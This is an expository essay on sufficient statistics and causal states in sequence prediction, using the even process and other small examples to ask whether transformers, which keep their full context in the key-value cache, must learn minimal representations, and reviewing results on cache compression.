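# Non-minimal sufficient statistics in attention models that retain the full context

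## What are sufficient statistics and causal states?

A sufficient statistic for prediction is a function of a sequence's past that predicts the whole future as well as the full past does. A sequence can have many sufficient statistics. The smallest, called the minimal sufficient statistic, is essentially unique and sorts pasts into classes called causal states. Dividing these classes further takes more memory and does not improve prediction.

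This freedom matters for neural networks that learn to predict text. A transformer, the standard architecture for large language models, can use every token in its context for each prediction, whereas a recurrent network has to fit the past into a memory of fixed size. It is natural to look for the minimal statistic in either network, but it is not obvious why training should produce it in a model that never has to discard anything.

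### Sequences, prediction and loss

A stochastic process is an endless sequence of random variables, each taking its value from a fixed set, together with a probability for every finite stretch of values. In language modelling the values are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The theory below assumes that the process is stationary, meaning that the probability of a stretch does not depend on where in the sequence it begins. A cut at any point divides the sequence into the past, which is everything before the cut, and the future, which is everything after it.

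In next-token prediction, a model uses a past to assign a probability to each token that could come next. During training, the loss for each prediction is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. With logarithms to base 2, the loss is one bit if that probability was 1/2 and zero if it was 1. The cross-entropy loss is the average of these losses over the data.

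Its floor depends on entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty. For a random variable X,

H[X] = −Σ P(x) log₂ P(x).

A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. The conditional entropy H[X|Y] is the average uncertainty that remains about X once Y is known. Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025) apply this to training in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*. At each position, the expected loss is at least the entropy of the next token given the context, and it reaches that minimum only if the model's probabilities equal the true ones. As the context grows, the minimum approaches the entropy rate, which is the uncertainty per token that remains however much of the past is known.

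All of this concerns the model's outputs. Two networks that give the same probabilities have the same loss, even if their internal computations differ.

### Sufficiency, minimality and causal states

Shalizi and Moore point out in *What Is a Macrostate?* that any method of prediction treats some pasts as equivalent. For instance, a model that uses only the last five tokens cannot distinguish two pasts that differ only before those tokens. A statistic R of the past therefore partitions the set of all pasts, with two pasts in the same class when R takes the same value on both.

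R is sufficient for prediction when past and future are conditionally independent given R:

P(past, future | R) = P(past | R) · P(future | R).

Once R is known, the rest of the past doesn't change the probability of any future, where "future" means the whole sequence of later tokens. A statistic can be sufficient for the next token but not for later ones, because two pasts can give the same probabilities for the next token and different probabilities for the one after. Riechers and colleagues note that a recurrent predictor that merged two such pasts would predict less accurately at some later position.

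The full past is trivially sufficient. In *Computational Mechanics*, Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999) define causal states by grouping two pasts together exactly when they give the same probability distribution over futures. (Computational mechanics is a branch of physics that uses the statistics of a process to determine how much information the process stores and how it uses that information.) They proved that the causal states are a minimal sufficient statistic, meaning a sufficient statistic that is a function of every other one.

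The partition given by any sufficient statistic is a refinement of the causal states, meaning that each of its classes lies within a single causal state. Splitting a causal state preserves sufficiency because all of its parts lead to the same forecast. A class that included parts of two causal states would blend two different forecasts, so the statistic would no longer be sufficient.

The entropy of the causal states, H[S], is the statistical complexity of the process. Shalizi and Crutchfield read it as the average amount of memory, in bits, that the process keeps about its past, and it is the least that an exact classical predictor can hold. They add that this reading depends on minimality. Without it, one could elaborate the internal states at will while generating the same process, and the entropy would grow without bound. For any sufficient statistic R the causal state is a function of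 R, so the entropy of R splits into two parts:

H[R] = H[S] + H[R|S].

The second term is the surplus information, the part of R that does not help predict the future. It is zero only if R is minimal.

The current causal state and the next token together determine the next causal state, a property that *Taxonomy of Prediction* (2025) calls unifilarity. A predictor that reads a sequence in order can therefore discard the past, keep only the current causal state and update it with each new token. The causal states and these transitions make up the process's ε-machine, a term that *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026) still uses.

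### How a transformer and a recurrent network read a sequence

A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and keeps a separate running vector, called the residual stream, at every position. Each layer reads from this vector and adds its results back to it. Lecture slides from Rose-Hulman (2025) distinguish the two main parts of a layer. Attention brings in information from the residual streams at other positions, while the feedforward part works on one token at a time. In left-to-right language modelling, the setting Jurafsky and Martin (2025) discuss in *Speech and Language Processing*, a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the current position into probabilities for the next token. The next position goes through the same layers with its own vector. Attention can again reach all the earlier positions,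 whose intermediate results stay in memory as the key-value cache, so no single vector has to carry a summary of the past from one token to the next.

A recurrent network has such a vector, called the recurrent state. Its size is fixed, the same after ten tokens as after ten thousand. At each step, a learned function takes the old state and the new token and returns a new state, from which the network computes its probabilities for what comes next. The network can't look at earlier tokens again, so the state must already contain any information from them that later predictions depend on.

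### The even process

A very small process is enough to show how far apart two sufficient statistics can be. The even process has two hidden states, A and B, and two tokens, 0 and 1. From state A it emits 0 and stays in A, or emits 1 and moves to B, each with probability 1/2. From state B it always emits 1 and returns to A. An observer sees only the tokens, for example

0 1 1 0 0 1 1 1 1 0.

Between any two 0s the number of 1s is even, hence the name.

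The rule is simple, but no window of fixed length captures it. An observer would have to count from the last 0, and a window of any length may contain only 1s, which leaves that 0 outside it. Crutchfield and Feldman note in *Regularities Unseen, Randomness Observed* (2003) that no Markov source of finite order can generate the process.

How often is the process in each state? It enters B only from A, and half of its visits to A lead there, so B is half as common as A. The two probabilities add up to 1, which makes them 2/3 for A and 1/3 for B. The next token is a fair coin flip in A (1 bit of uncertainty) and a certainty in B (0 bits), so the entropy rate is

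2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0 = 2/3 bit per token.

States A and B give different futures, starting with the very next token, and nothing else about the past matters once the state is known. They are therefore the two causal states, and the statistical complexity is

−(2/3) log₂(2/3) − (1/3) log₂(1/3) = log₂ 3 − 2/3 ≈ 0.918 bits.

*Information Accessibility and Cryptic Processes* (Mahoney, Ellison and Crutchfield, 2009) gives closed forms for the general case in which state A emits 0 with probability p. The statistical complexity is H(1/(2−p)) and the entropy rate is H(p)/(2−p), where H(q) is the entropy of a coin with bias q. At p = 1/2, these formulas give the two figures above.

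An observer can recover the state from the tokens. Only A emits a 0, and the process stays in A when it does, so the process is always in A after a 0. Each 1 after that flips the state, so the process is in A if the number of 1s since the last 0 is even and in B if it is odd.

The one exception is a past consisting entirely of 1s, which has no 0 to count from. The observer then has only a belief state, a probability distribution over the generator's hidden states given the past. It starts at 2/3 for A and 1/3 for B. The first 1 moves it to 1/2 and 1/2, the second moves it back to 2/3 and 1/3, and it keeps alternating until a 0 arrives. Strictly speaking, these two distributions are additional causal states, which Shalizi and Crutchfield call transient. They hardly matter for long pasts, because the probability of an unbroken run of 1s from the start is 1/32 after 10 tokens and 2⁻⁵⁰ (less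 than 10⁻¹⁵) after 100.

The exception affects the loss near the start of a sequence. The uncertainty about the first token is 0.918 bits. It averages 0.874 bits for the second token and 0.792 for the third, then keeps falling towards 2/3 of a bit as the chance that no 0 has appeared shrinks. When Riechers and colleagues trained transformers on the even process, the loss at each position converged on the theoretical curve, so the networks had learned to predict the process about as well as possible. This result doesn't show how they kept track of the state, since more than one way of doing so leads to the same curve.

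### Three statistics, one forecast

The minimal sufficient statistic R is the parity, "even" or "odd", of the number of 1s since the last 0. It is the same as the causal state, so its entropy is 0.918 bits and its surplus is zero.

Suppose a predictor keeps the run length itself, 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on. The forecast does not change, because the run length determines the parity. The memory does. The run length is 0 whenever the last token was a 0, which has probability 1/3. Lengths 1 and 2 then have probability 1/6 each, lengths 3 and 4 have 1/12 each, and the pattern continues, halving with every further pair. Within state A the possible lengths are 0, 2, 4 and so on, with conditional probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The entropy of that distribution is

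1 × 1/2 + 2 × 1/4 + 3 × 1/8 + … = 2 bits.

The odd lengths within state B follow the same distribution, so the surplus information is exactly 2 bits and the run length has an entropy of 2.918 bits. The extra 2 bits record the number of complete pairs of 1s since the last 0, which does not affect any future token.

A predictor could also keep the full history. For a 100-token history, the starting state and the tokens together have an entropy of 67.6 bits, with 0.918 bits from the starting state and 2/3 bit from each token. The tokens alone have practically the same entropy because they reveal the starting state. An even number of 1s before the first 0 means that the process began in A, and an odd number means B. (All-ones histories are again a negligible exception.) This fits the pattern in *Regularities Unseen, Randomness Observed*, where the entropy of a long block approaches a straight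 line whose slope is the entropy rate. The paper's numerical estimate of the line's intercept, 0.902 bits, is slightly below the exact 0.918.

| Statistic | Entropy | Surplus information |
|---|---|---|
| Parity of the run of 1s since the last 0 | 0.918 bits | 0 |
| Length of that run | 2.918 bits | 2 bits |
| Full history of 100 tokens | about 67.6 bits | about 66.7 bits |

The surplus of the first two statistics does not change with sequence length, but that of the full history grows by 2/3 bit per token, reaching about 667 bits at 1,000 tokens.

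Infinitely many statistics lie in between. The run length modulo 4 is sufficient because the remainder determines parity, and its surplus is 0.918 bits. The run length modulo 3 is not sufficient, although it distinguishes more classes than parity does. It groups lengths 1 and 4 together, but the next token must be a 1 after a run of length 1 and is a coin flip after a run of length 4. More classes therefore don't guarantee a better forecast, because the forecast depends on which run lengths are grouped together.

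Once a 0 has appeared, parity, run length and full history all give the same probabilities at every position, and so the same loss. Any preference among them must therefore come from something other than predictive accuracy. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) observe that an optimal predictor needs only the information that the past reveals about the future. This sets a lower limit on what a network must represent, but no upper limit. Riechers and colleagues give a reason to stay near the lower limit, which is that the number of possible pasts grows exponentially with length, so a predictor with finite memory cannot keep a separate entry for each.

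That reason clearly applies to a recurrent network, which must fit whatever it keeps into a vector of fixed size. It is much less clear that it applies to a transformer, which can still access all 100 tokens. After training on the even process, the transformer might keep the parity, the count or the whole history.

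## What do the uniqueness theorems leave open?

Parity, run length and full history predict the even process equally well. This is consistent with the theorem that the causal states are unique, because the theorem covers only predictors that already hold as little information as possible. Shalizi and Crutchfield prove it using a lemma about refinements and a theorem about minimality. Their short proofs show which conclusions follow from accurate prediction and which need a further assumption.

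### Exact predictors refine the causal states

Shalizi and Crutchfield compare the causal states S with what they call prescient rivals. A prescient rival R is a function of the past that leaves no more uncertainty about the future than S does, however far ahead one looks:

H[next L tokens | R] = H[next L tokens | S] for every L.

Their refinement lemma is that each class of R lies within a single causal state, apart from pasts whose total probability is zero.

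To prove it, suppose that some class of R contains pasts from two causal states, both with positive probability. The forecast for that class is a weighted average of the two states' forecasts, which differ at some length L, since otherwise the two states would be the same. The entropy of a mixture of different distributions is greater than the weighted average of their entropies, so the class leaves more uncertainty about the next L tokens than the causal states do. No other class can offset this, because the causal states already predict as well as the full past, and no function of the past can predict better, so R cannot be a prescient rival.

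The run length modulo 3 mixes the two states of the even process, which makes the next token harder to predict. In the class of lengths 1, 4, 7 and so on, state A has probability 1/3 and state B has probability 2/3. If the predictor kept the states apart, its average uncertainty about the next token would be 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 0 = 0.333 bits. The merged forecast gives a 0 a probability of 1/6, which has an entropy of 0.650 bits. Averaged over all three classes, merging the states adds about 0.21 bits of uncertainty per token.

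Hong (2026), in *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models*, gives the general formula for the excess next-token loss from merging states. It is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence (the number of extra bits from using one distribution in place of another) between the true probabilities and the merged ones. Training on cross-entropy therefore penalises merging states with different forecasts, but not splitting a causal state, which adds nothing to the divergence.

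A real network never reaches the minimum loss exactly, so the lemma applies to it only approximately. If its loss is 0.001 bits above the minimum, it may have merged some states that are rare or whose next-token forecasts hardly differ.

The lemma also places no restriction on a network's internal state after a past of zero probability. For example, the even process never produces 0 1 0, but a trained network still has some internal state after reading that string.

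### Where the uniqueness theorem assumes minimality

By the lemma, the class of R determines the causal state, so S = g(R) for some function g. Minimality follows in one line, because a function of a variable can't have more entropy than the variable itself:

H[S] = H[g(R)] ≤ H[R].

The uniqueness theorems concern prediction of the whole future. A process that repeats 0 0 1 forever has three equally likely causal states, one for each position in the cycle, and a statistical complexity of log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits. Predicting just the next token requires knowing only whether it is a 1, which takes 0.918 bits. Shalizi and Crutchfield (2000), in *Pattern Discovery and Computational Mechanics*, note that truncated causal states can be built in the same way for any fixed horizon and are minimal for that horizon.

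The uniqueness theorem adds a condition. Suppose that a prescient rival has the same entropy as the causal states, H[R] = H[S]. Then R and S determine each other, again up to pasts of zero probability. The proof writes the information that R and S share in two ways:

H[S] − H[S|R] = H[R] − H[R|S].

The lemma makes H[S|R] zero, which leaves

H[R|S] = H[R] − H[S].

If the two entropies are equal, the right-hand side is zero, so the causal state determines R. Since R also determines the causal state, both are the same partition under different labels.

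Accurate prediction guarantees only that H[S|R] = 0. Uniqueness also requires H[R|S] = 0, which follows from assuming that R is as small as S. Without that assumption, H[R|S] = H[R] − H[S] still holds, but it only measures how much more information R holds than S.

The assumption of equal entropies also excludes no refinements when the statistical complexity is infinite, because every refinement then has infinite entropy too. Shalizi and Crutchfield define the complexity only where the sum converges.

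They also prove that no prescient rival has less uncertainty about its own next state than the causal states have about theirs. This doesn't single out the causal states, because a rival can tie. In the even process, the uncertainty about the next causal state averages 2/3 bit, the same as the entropy rate. The average is also 2/3 bit for the run length, since an even run length resets to 0 or grows by one with equal probability, and an odd one always grows by one. A learner that preferred the most predictable internal transitions would therefore have no reason to choose parity over the run length.

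All these results assume a stationary process with known probabilities. Shalizi and Crutchfield say in their later paper that it is unclear how best to relax the stationarity assumption. Documents have beginnings and ends, so the theorems are an idealisation when applied to language models.

### Every refinement is sufficient

The lemma also has a converse. Let R be any function of the past that determines the causal state, so that S = g(R). Then

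P(future | R) = E[P(future | past) | R] = E[P(future | S) | R] = P(future | S).

The first equality holds because R is a function of the past, so its forecast is an average of the forecasts from the pasts in its class. The second follows from the definition of causal states, by which a past and its causal state give the same forecast. The third holds because all the pasts in a class of R share one causal state, so the average is over identical forecasts.

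Requiring R to be a function of the past rules out representations such as the pair "causal state and next token", which determines the causal state but also contains information about the future that no predictor could have. Left-to-right transformers and recurrent networks meet this requirement automatically, because neither has access to later tokens. Letting R also depend on independent random noise would do no harm, because the noise carries no information about the future.

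Together, the lemma and its converse show that the sufficient statistics are exactly the refinements of the causal states, up to pasts of zero probability. A representation that predicts the whole future optimally must therefore separate all the causal states, but it can also make any number of further distinctions among pasts.

Crutchfield and Shalizi, in *Thermodynamic Depth of Causal States*, use a ring of three states to show that a model can have arbitrarily many more states than its process needs. Each state either emits a 0 and stays put or emits a 1 and moves to the next, with probability 1/2 each. The output is a sequence of fair coin flips, so the process has one causal state and needs no memory. Inserting more states into the ring doesn't change the output, and they call the resulting machines "Rube Goldberg" automata.

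A ring of n equally likely states has an entropy of log₂ n bits, or 10 bits for 1,024 states. A predictor that starts at a known position and follows the ring counts 1s modulo n. This count is a function of the past and is sufficient, but none of it is needed for prediction.

### Thirty sufficient partitions of seven histories

One can count the alternatives for short histories of the even process. *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes* (Barnett and Crutchfield, 2014) defines this process by an even-block rule. Of the eight binary strings of length 3, only 0 1 0 breaks the rule. The other seven fall into three classes according to their forecasts.

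| Histories | Probability of the class | Chance that the next token is 0 | Ways to partition the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000, 011, 100, 110 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 15 |
| 001, 101 | 1/6 | 0 | 2 |
| 111 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1 |

The history 111 is separate from the others because it leaves A and B equally likely, so a 0 is half as likely as it is in A.

A sufficient statistic may divide each class in any way but may not mix classes. There are 15 ways to partition a set of four: one leaves the set whole, seven make two parts, six make three and one makes four. A pair has two partitions and a single history has one, so the three classes can be divided in 15 × 2 × 1 = 30 ways. Only the one that leaves all three classes whole is minimal.

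Seven histories have 877 partitions in all, so accurate prediction rules out 847 of them. That is a strong constraint, but it stops well short of a unique answer. The minimal partition has an entropy of 1.459 bits and the finest, which keeps all seven histories apart, has 2.585. (The lower figure is above the statistical complexity of 0.918 bits because 111 leaves the state uncertain, and this is still common after only three tokens.)

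With one more token there are twelve histories, in classes of seven, four and one, so the number of sufficient partitions is 877 × 15 × 1 = 13,155. A longer context allows more needless distinctions about the past, so the number of equally good predictors grows very quickly.

### The same gap in automata and linear systems

Automata theory has long had a version of this result, and Shalizi and Crutchfield compare their construction with it. A deterministic finite automaton reads a string one symbol at a time, moves between a finite number of states, and accepts or rejects the string according to the state it ends in. The strings it accepts form its language. Two strings are equivalent if no continuation leads to acceptance for one and rejection for the other, much as two pasts share a causal state if they give the same forecast. By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a finite automaton can recognise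 a language only if the number of equivalence classes is finite. The smallest deterministic automaton for the language then has one state per class and is unique except for the names of its states.

An automaton needs only two states to recognise the language of strings with an even number of 1s. One that counts 1s modulo 4 and accepts on remainders 0 and 2 recognises the same language with four states. A standard minimisation algorithm would merge remainder 0 with 2 and remainder 1 with 3, but minimisation is a separate step. The larger automaton already classifies every string correctly, so merging states would not improve its accuracy.

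Even a minimal model isn't always unique. A nondeterministic automaton, which can have several possible moves on the same symbol, may have several smallest versions with different structures. Stochastic processes raise a similar problem when they are modelled with hidden generators instead of predictors. Crutchfield and Shalizi describe a process generated by a three-state hidden Markov model, whose transition probabilities give those states an entropy of 1.5 bits. The same process has infinitely many causal states and a statistical complexity of about 2.71 bits. This is consistent with the minimality theorem, which covers only states that are functions of the past. The hidden state isn't one, because an observer can't always work it out from the tokens. The theorem does apply to ordinary networks, because they compute their internal states from the tokens they read.

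Linear systems are a closer parallel to networks, because their states are vectors. In a standard linear model, the state x, the input u and the output y satisfy

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t) and y(t) = C x(t).

Many choices of the matrices A, B and C define the same map from inputs to outputs. Control theorists call each such choice a realisation, and a minimal one has the shortest possible state vector. Any two minimal realisations of that map differ only by a change of basis, which replaces A, B and C with TAT⁻¹, TB and CT⁻¹ for some invertible matrix T.

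Larger realisations can differ by more than a change of basis. For example, one can append a coordinate that halves at every step, or one that shrinks by a tenth, and give it zero weight in C. Both systems produce the same output, but no change of basis turns one into the other, because their A matrices have different eigenvalues.

Hong proves counterparts of both facts for language models, with sufficiency defined for the next token only. Multiplying a model's internal vector by an invertible matrix and adjusting the output layer to match leaves the token probabilities unchanged. Extending a sufficient vector T with an extra part s that the output layer ignores keeps the loss at its minimum, however s behaves. In Hong's example, s drifts at random. If the model then runs forward on its own predicted vectors, without reading new tokens, the expected squared error in s grows in proportion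 to the number of steps, but the token loss doesn't change.

Hong's main positive result assumes that the sufficient vector has a full-rank covariance matrix, meaning that no coordinate is a linear combination of the others. This assumption still allows a useless coordinate that varies independently of the others.

Even a perfect uniqueness theorem would therefore fix only a partition, not a particular set of vectors. Surplus appears only when the vector varies within a causal state, so a network could represent states A and B by any two distinct vectors and have no surplus.

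### When a finer statistic stops being sufficient

There is a known exception to the rule that refining a sufficient statistic keeps it sufficient. It comes from classical statistics, where sufficiency refers to a whole family of probability distributions. A statistic is sufficient for the family if, given its value, the conditional distribution of the data is the same for every member. D. L. Burkholder showed in 1961 that a statistic finer than a sufficient one can fail this test when the family is undominated. In such a family, no single σ-finite measure gives positive size to every event that has positive probability under some member. (A measure is σ-finite if one can cut the space into countably many pieces of finite size.)

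*Properties of Conditional Expectation Operators and Sufficient Subfields* (Tausz, 2010) gives a counterexample on the two diagonals of the plane, without the origin. For each positive number a, one distribution puts probability 1/4 on each of the four points (±a, ±a). One statistic identifies a point up to reflection in the horizontal axis, and another up to reflection in the vertical axis. Each statistic is sufficient, but the pair is not, even though together they determine the point.

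For the pair to be sufficient, a single function of the information it provides would have to determine correctly, for every a, which diagonal the point is on. In Tausz's construction, that information consists only of events that are countable or have a countable complement, and a diagonal is neither. A suitable function is easy to find for one value of a, since only four points matter, but the pair fails to be sufficient because the same function must work for uncountably many values.

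With one known process there is only one distribution, so the converse proof above applies. The converse also holds for a learner that does not know the process, provided that its pasts are finite strings from a finite vocabulary. There are only countably many such strings, so one measure with positive weight on each of them dominates every possible family of distributions. Burkholder's exception therefore does not rule out finer representations in a language model.

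### The missing reason to minimise

Shalizi and Crutchfield get their minimality premise from Occam's razor. Their stated goal is to predict as accurately as possible with as little memory as possible, and they conclude that the razor "all but forces us to use" the causal states. This is good advice for a scientist choosing between models, but it is not evidence about what a trained network does, because cross-entropy loss measures only predictive accuracy, not memory use.

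To argue that training leads to a unique representation, one can use the loss to show that R is approximately sufficient, and then the refinement lemma to show that R approximately determines the causal state. One must also explain separately why H[R|S] shrinks to zero. Something in the architecture, the training objective or the optimiser has to penalise surplus information.

A general preference for simplicity may not be enough. Shalizi and Crutchfield stress that statistical complexity is not a description length. The minimum description length principle favours the model for which the description of the model, plus the description of the data given the model, is shortest. The two measures can rank models differently. "Keep every token" is a very short rule, but the entropy of the resulting state grows without limit, while tracking parity takes a slightly longer rule and only two states.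 A learner biased towards short rules could well store the history, so the preference for simplicity has to apply to the information the network retains.

The penalty also has to be the right strength. The same paper describes a frontier of predictors, each the smallest possible for its accuracy, that runs from a single state with no memory up to the causal states. If training on the even process added β × H[R] to the loss per token, parity would beat the run length for any positive β, because it is 2 bits smaller and predicts just as well. But a predictor that ignores the past loses 0.252 bits per token relative to parity and saves 0.918 bits of memory. Once β exceeds about 0.27, this memoryless predictor scores better than parity, so the penalty favours discarding information that prediction needs.

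## Which part of a transformer must be sufficient?

Before asking whether a network keeps surplus information, one has to decide what to count as its representation R. For a recurrent network the choice is easy, because only the recurrent state carries information from one token to the next. A transformer has at least three candidates:

- the final vector, which is the residual stream at the current position after the last layer
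- the residual stream at the current position across all layers, meaning the vectors between the layers taken together
- the key-value cache of the current position and all earlier ones

Next-token training constrains a transformer's internal representations differently because different parts of the network use them. In every layer, attention computes a query, a key and a value for each position. It compares the position's query with its own key and those of earlier positions, then averages the corresponding values, weighted by how well their keys match the query. The cache stores the keys and values.

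### The final vector

Only the output layer uses the final vector. The last layer computes its keys and values from its input, so the final vector, which is its output, is never cached. During generation, this vector affects later positions only through the generated token. At the minimum loss, it must therefore be a sufficient statistic for the next token, but the loss requires nothing more of it.

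In the even process, a final vector that gives the correct next-symbol probabilities is sufficient for predicting the whole future. The process has four causal states, including the transient ones, and each gives a different probability that the next symbol is 0 (1/2, 0, 1/3 and 1/4), so the vector has to distinguish all four.

The random–random–XOR process is less demanding. It emits two fair random bits, then a third that is 0 if the two were equal and 1 if they differed, and starts again. Once an observer knows where in the cycle the process is, there are five causal states:

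| What the observer knows | Probability | Next token |
|---|---|---|
| A new cycle is about to start | 1/3 | fair coin |
| The first bit was 0 | 1/6 | fair coin |
| The first bit was 1 | 1/6 | fair coin |
| The two bits were equal | 1/6 | 0 |
| The two bits differed | 1/6 | 1 |

These states have an entropy of 2.252 bits. A final vector that merged the three coin-flip states would have an entropy of 1.252 bits and would still always give the correct next-token probabilities. The final vector can therefore carry exactly 1 bit less information than the causal state without increasing the loss.

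### A perfect predictor with an insufficient final vector

Hu, Ahn and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Belief State Transformer* that this gap can occur. They call a vector a belief state if some randomised function of it can sample the rest of the sequence with the correct probabilities. A belief state is therefore sufficient for the whole future but need not be minimal. By their Theorem 3, a model can be a perfect next-token predictor for some sequences even though the input to its output layer is not a belief state.

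The proof is a small example. The data consist of two strings, ACA and BCB, each with probability 1/2, and the predictor uses final vectors with two coordinates.

| Past | Final vector | Next-token forecast | True remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | (−1, −1) | A or B, 1/2 each | ACA or BCB |
| A | (−1, 1) | C | CA |
| B | (−1, 1) | C | CB |
| AC | (1, −1) | A | A |
| BC | (1, 1) | B | B |

The loss is 1 bit on the first token and zero on the other two, and no predictor can do better. Yet the final vector is the same after A as after B, so at that position it holds none of the 1 bit that the ending depends on.

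One token later, the vectors for AC and BC differ again, although both end in C. A recurrent network with this vector as its state could not recover the difference and would lose another bit on the last token. A transformer can attend to the first position, where the cache still distinguishes A from B. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) explain in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* that next-token training puts no pressure on a transformer to summarise the past at every step because it can do this lookup.

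Predicting further ahead does not necessarily help. Suppose that the model must use the same vector to forecast each of the next few tokens separately. Hu and colleagues' example for this case has four equally likely strings: DAA, DBB, SAB and SBA. After either D or S, each of the next two tokens is A or B with equal probability, so one vector can serve for both pasts. But the two tokens are always the same after D and always different after S. A sufficient statistic for the future has to determine the joint distribution of later tokens, not just the distribution of each one. (The Belief State Transformer itself has a different training objective, designed to produce a sufficient vector.)

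Both theorems show only that such predictors exist. Whether training finds them is an empirical question.

### The residual stream at one position

Unlike the final vector, the vectors in the lower layers affect later positions, because each layer computes its keys and values from them. During training, the loss at a later position therefore also adjusts the computation at earlier ones. In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) distinguish two ways an earlier position can come to hold features useful for later predictions. In "pre-caching", the network computes features at the earlier position that only later predictions need. In "breadcrumbs", the features that help with the current prediction happen to help with later ones too.

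To separate the two, they trained "myopic" models, in which the loss at one position could not change the hidden states at earlier positions, though it could still train the weights that turn those states into keys and values. They first tried a synthetic task in which preparing early helps, because some outputs required the sum of ten sines, one for each of the ten preceding inputs. An ordinary two-layer transformer computed each sine at the position where its input arrived, before any output needed it. In one version of the task, this transformer's normalised loss was 0.003, compared with 1.03 for the myopic model and 1.26 for always answering zero.

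Natural text gave a much smaller difference. With the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 architecture, the loss was 3.28 after ordinary training and 3.40 after myopic training, compared with 5.33 for a model with no access to earlier positions. Most of the benefit from earlier positions therefore didn't depend on training them to help predict later tokens. This suggests that small language models are under only weak pressure to store information at a position that is useful only for later predictions, though Wu and colleagues found that pre-caching mattered more in larger models, up to 2.8 billion parameters.

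In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) hypothesize that the residual stream at one position, taken across all layers, must be sufficient for the whole future, though they note that the argument is much less direct than for recurrent networks. They trained small transformers on known processes and used linear regression to predict the belief state (here, the distribution over the generator's hidden states) from the networks' activations.

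The regression succeeded on the final layer for a process called Mess3, whose next-token forecasts preserve the distances between belief states well. It failed on the final layer for the random–random–XOR process, as one would expect if the network merges states with the same next-token forecast. For that process, it also failed on every other single layer but succeeded on the activations of all layers joined together. The distances between belief states in this joint representation closely matched the true distances (R² = 0.95). They matched the distances between next-token forecasts much less well (R² = 0.31).

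A failed linear regression does not prove that a layer lacks the information, because the layer could encode it non-linearly. The successful regression on the joined layers is stronger evidence, because it shows that these trained networks had, at a single position, information that was not needed to predict the next token.

The loss does not force them to. Adding a second C to each of Hu and colleagues' strings gives ACCA and BCCB. At the first C, the next token is C in both strings, so the network can ignore the first token there and attend to it from the second C, where it determines the next token. The residual stream at the first C can then be identical in every layer for the two strings while the loss is still at its minimum. Shai, Marzen and colleagues therefore found a tendency of training on their processes, not a requirement of optimal prediction.

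### The cache as a growing recurrent state

What later positions can use from the past is the cache, so the cache has to supply whatever the coming tokens do not. Write v for the current final vector, C for the cache up to the current position, and x₁, x₂, x₃ for the next three tokens. A transformer with the minimum loss at every position satisfies

P(x₁, x₂, x₃ | past) = P(x₁ | v) · P(x₂ | C, x₁) · P(x₃ | C, x₁, x₂),

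and the product continues in the same way for longer futures. The final vector and the cache are therefore jointly sufficient for the whole future, and by the refinement lemma they determine the causal state. This is the sense in which an optimal transformer must hold a sufficient statistic. The requirement applies to the cache as a whole, which is why a single position, such as the first C in ACCA, can contribute nothing.

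The requirement is also very easy to meet. The first layer computes each position's key and value directly from its token, so the cache preserves the full history as long as different tokens get different keys or values. The cache is then sufficient, but it also keeps all the information in the history that prediction doesn't need.

*Transformers are Multi-State RNNs* (Oren, Hassid et al., 2024) describes a transformer as a recurrent network by generalising the recurrent state from one vector to a matrix with g(t) rows after t tokens. An ordinary recurrent network has g(t) = 1, a network with bounded memory has g(t) ≤ k for some constant k, and a transformer has g(t) = t. The transformer's state consists of the keys and values so far, and each update adds a row without changing the old ones.

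On this reading, an ordinary recurrent network may have to overwrite old information in its state to store something new, whereas a transformer only appends to its state.

Take a small transformer with 2 layers and a width of 64, whose keys and values are as wide as its residual stream. After 100 tokens its cache holds

2 layers × 100 positions × 2 vectors × 64 numbers = 25,600 numbers.

At 16 bits per number, the cache takes 409,600 bits, and it doubles by token 200. The causal state of the even process takes 0.918 bits at both points.

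However, the network computes every number in the cache from the tokens, so the cache cannot have more surplus information than the full history. For 100 tokens of the even process, that limit is about 66.7 bits, roughly one six-thousandth of the storage. The rest of the storage repeats the same information in forms that later layers can use. A program could delete the whole cache and recompute it from the text at each step without changing the predictions.

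### Deleting part of the cache

A trained transformer can lose some of its cache with little effect on its predictions. In 2024, Oren and colleagues limited the cache to a fixed size by dropping the entry with the lowest attention score at each step once it was full, without retraining the model. For three models of about 7 billion parameters, tested on books, 512 of 4,096 entries were enough to keep perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) within 0.4 points of its value with the full cache. A task that required finding specific details in long texts needed half of the cache.

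Newer methods also change the entries that remain. *Fast KV Compaction via Attention Matching* (Zweiger, Fu et al., 2026) constructs a small set of keys and values that reproduces the attention outputs of the full cache. It reports caches up to 50 times smaller, with little loss of quality on some datasets. *The KV-Surgeon* (Wagner, Roux et al., October 2026) improved on this by choosing each deletion according to how well the remaining entries could compensate for it. It tested four model sizes on multiple-choice questions about long articles and fictional patient records. Mean accuracy was 74.0% with the full cache and 65.1% with one fiftieth of it. With one fifth of the cache, the better methods scored between 72.9% and 73.7%.

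Results vary widely around the averages. At one fiftieth of the cache, Llama-3.1-8B scored 62.3% on the articles, compared with 62.7% with the full cache. Gemma-3-12B fell from 74.5% to 56.4% on the patient records. How much of a cache can be discarded depends heavily on the text and the questions.

*The risk of KV cache compression* (Haverbeck, Posada-Moreno and colleagues, 2026) explains part of this dependence. It considers attention sharp enough to pick out single tokens, and constructs caches that a compressor must cut to half their size. The compressor can do this without error if it knows the distribution of future queries. Otherwise, its worst-case error is at best a constant factor smaller than that of keeping a random sample. The same entries can therefore be unnecessary for one distribution of futures and essential for another. The theory of causal states avoids this problem by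 assuming that the process, and so the distribution of futures, is known.

Their own experiment is less informative. A 32-billion-parameter model scored 37.0% on a long-document benchmark both with its full cache and with about 5% of it. With a random sample of the cache of the same size, it scored 34.3%. The standard errors were about 4.6 points, so the test could not have detected a moderate loss.

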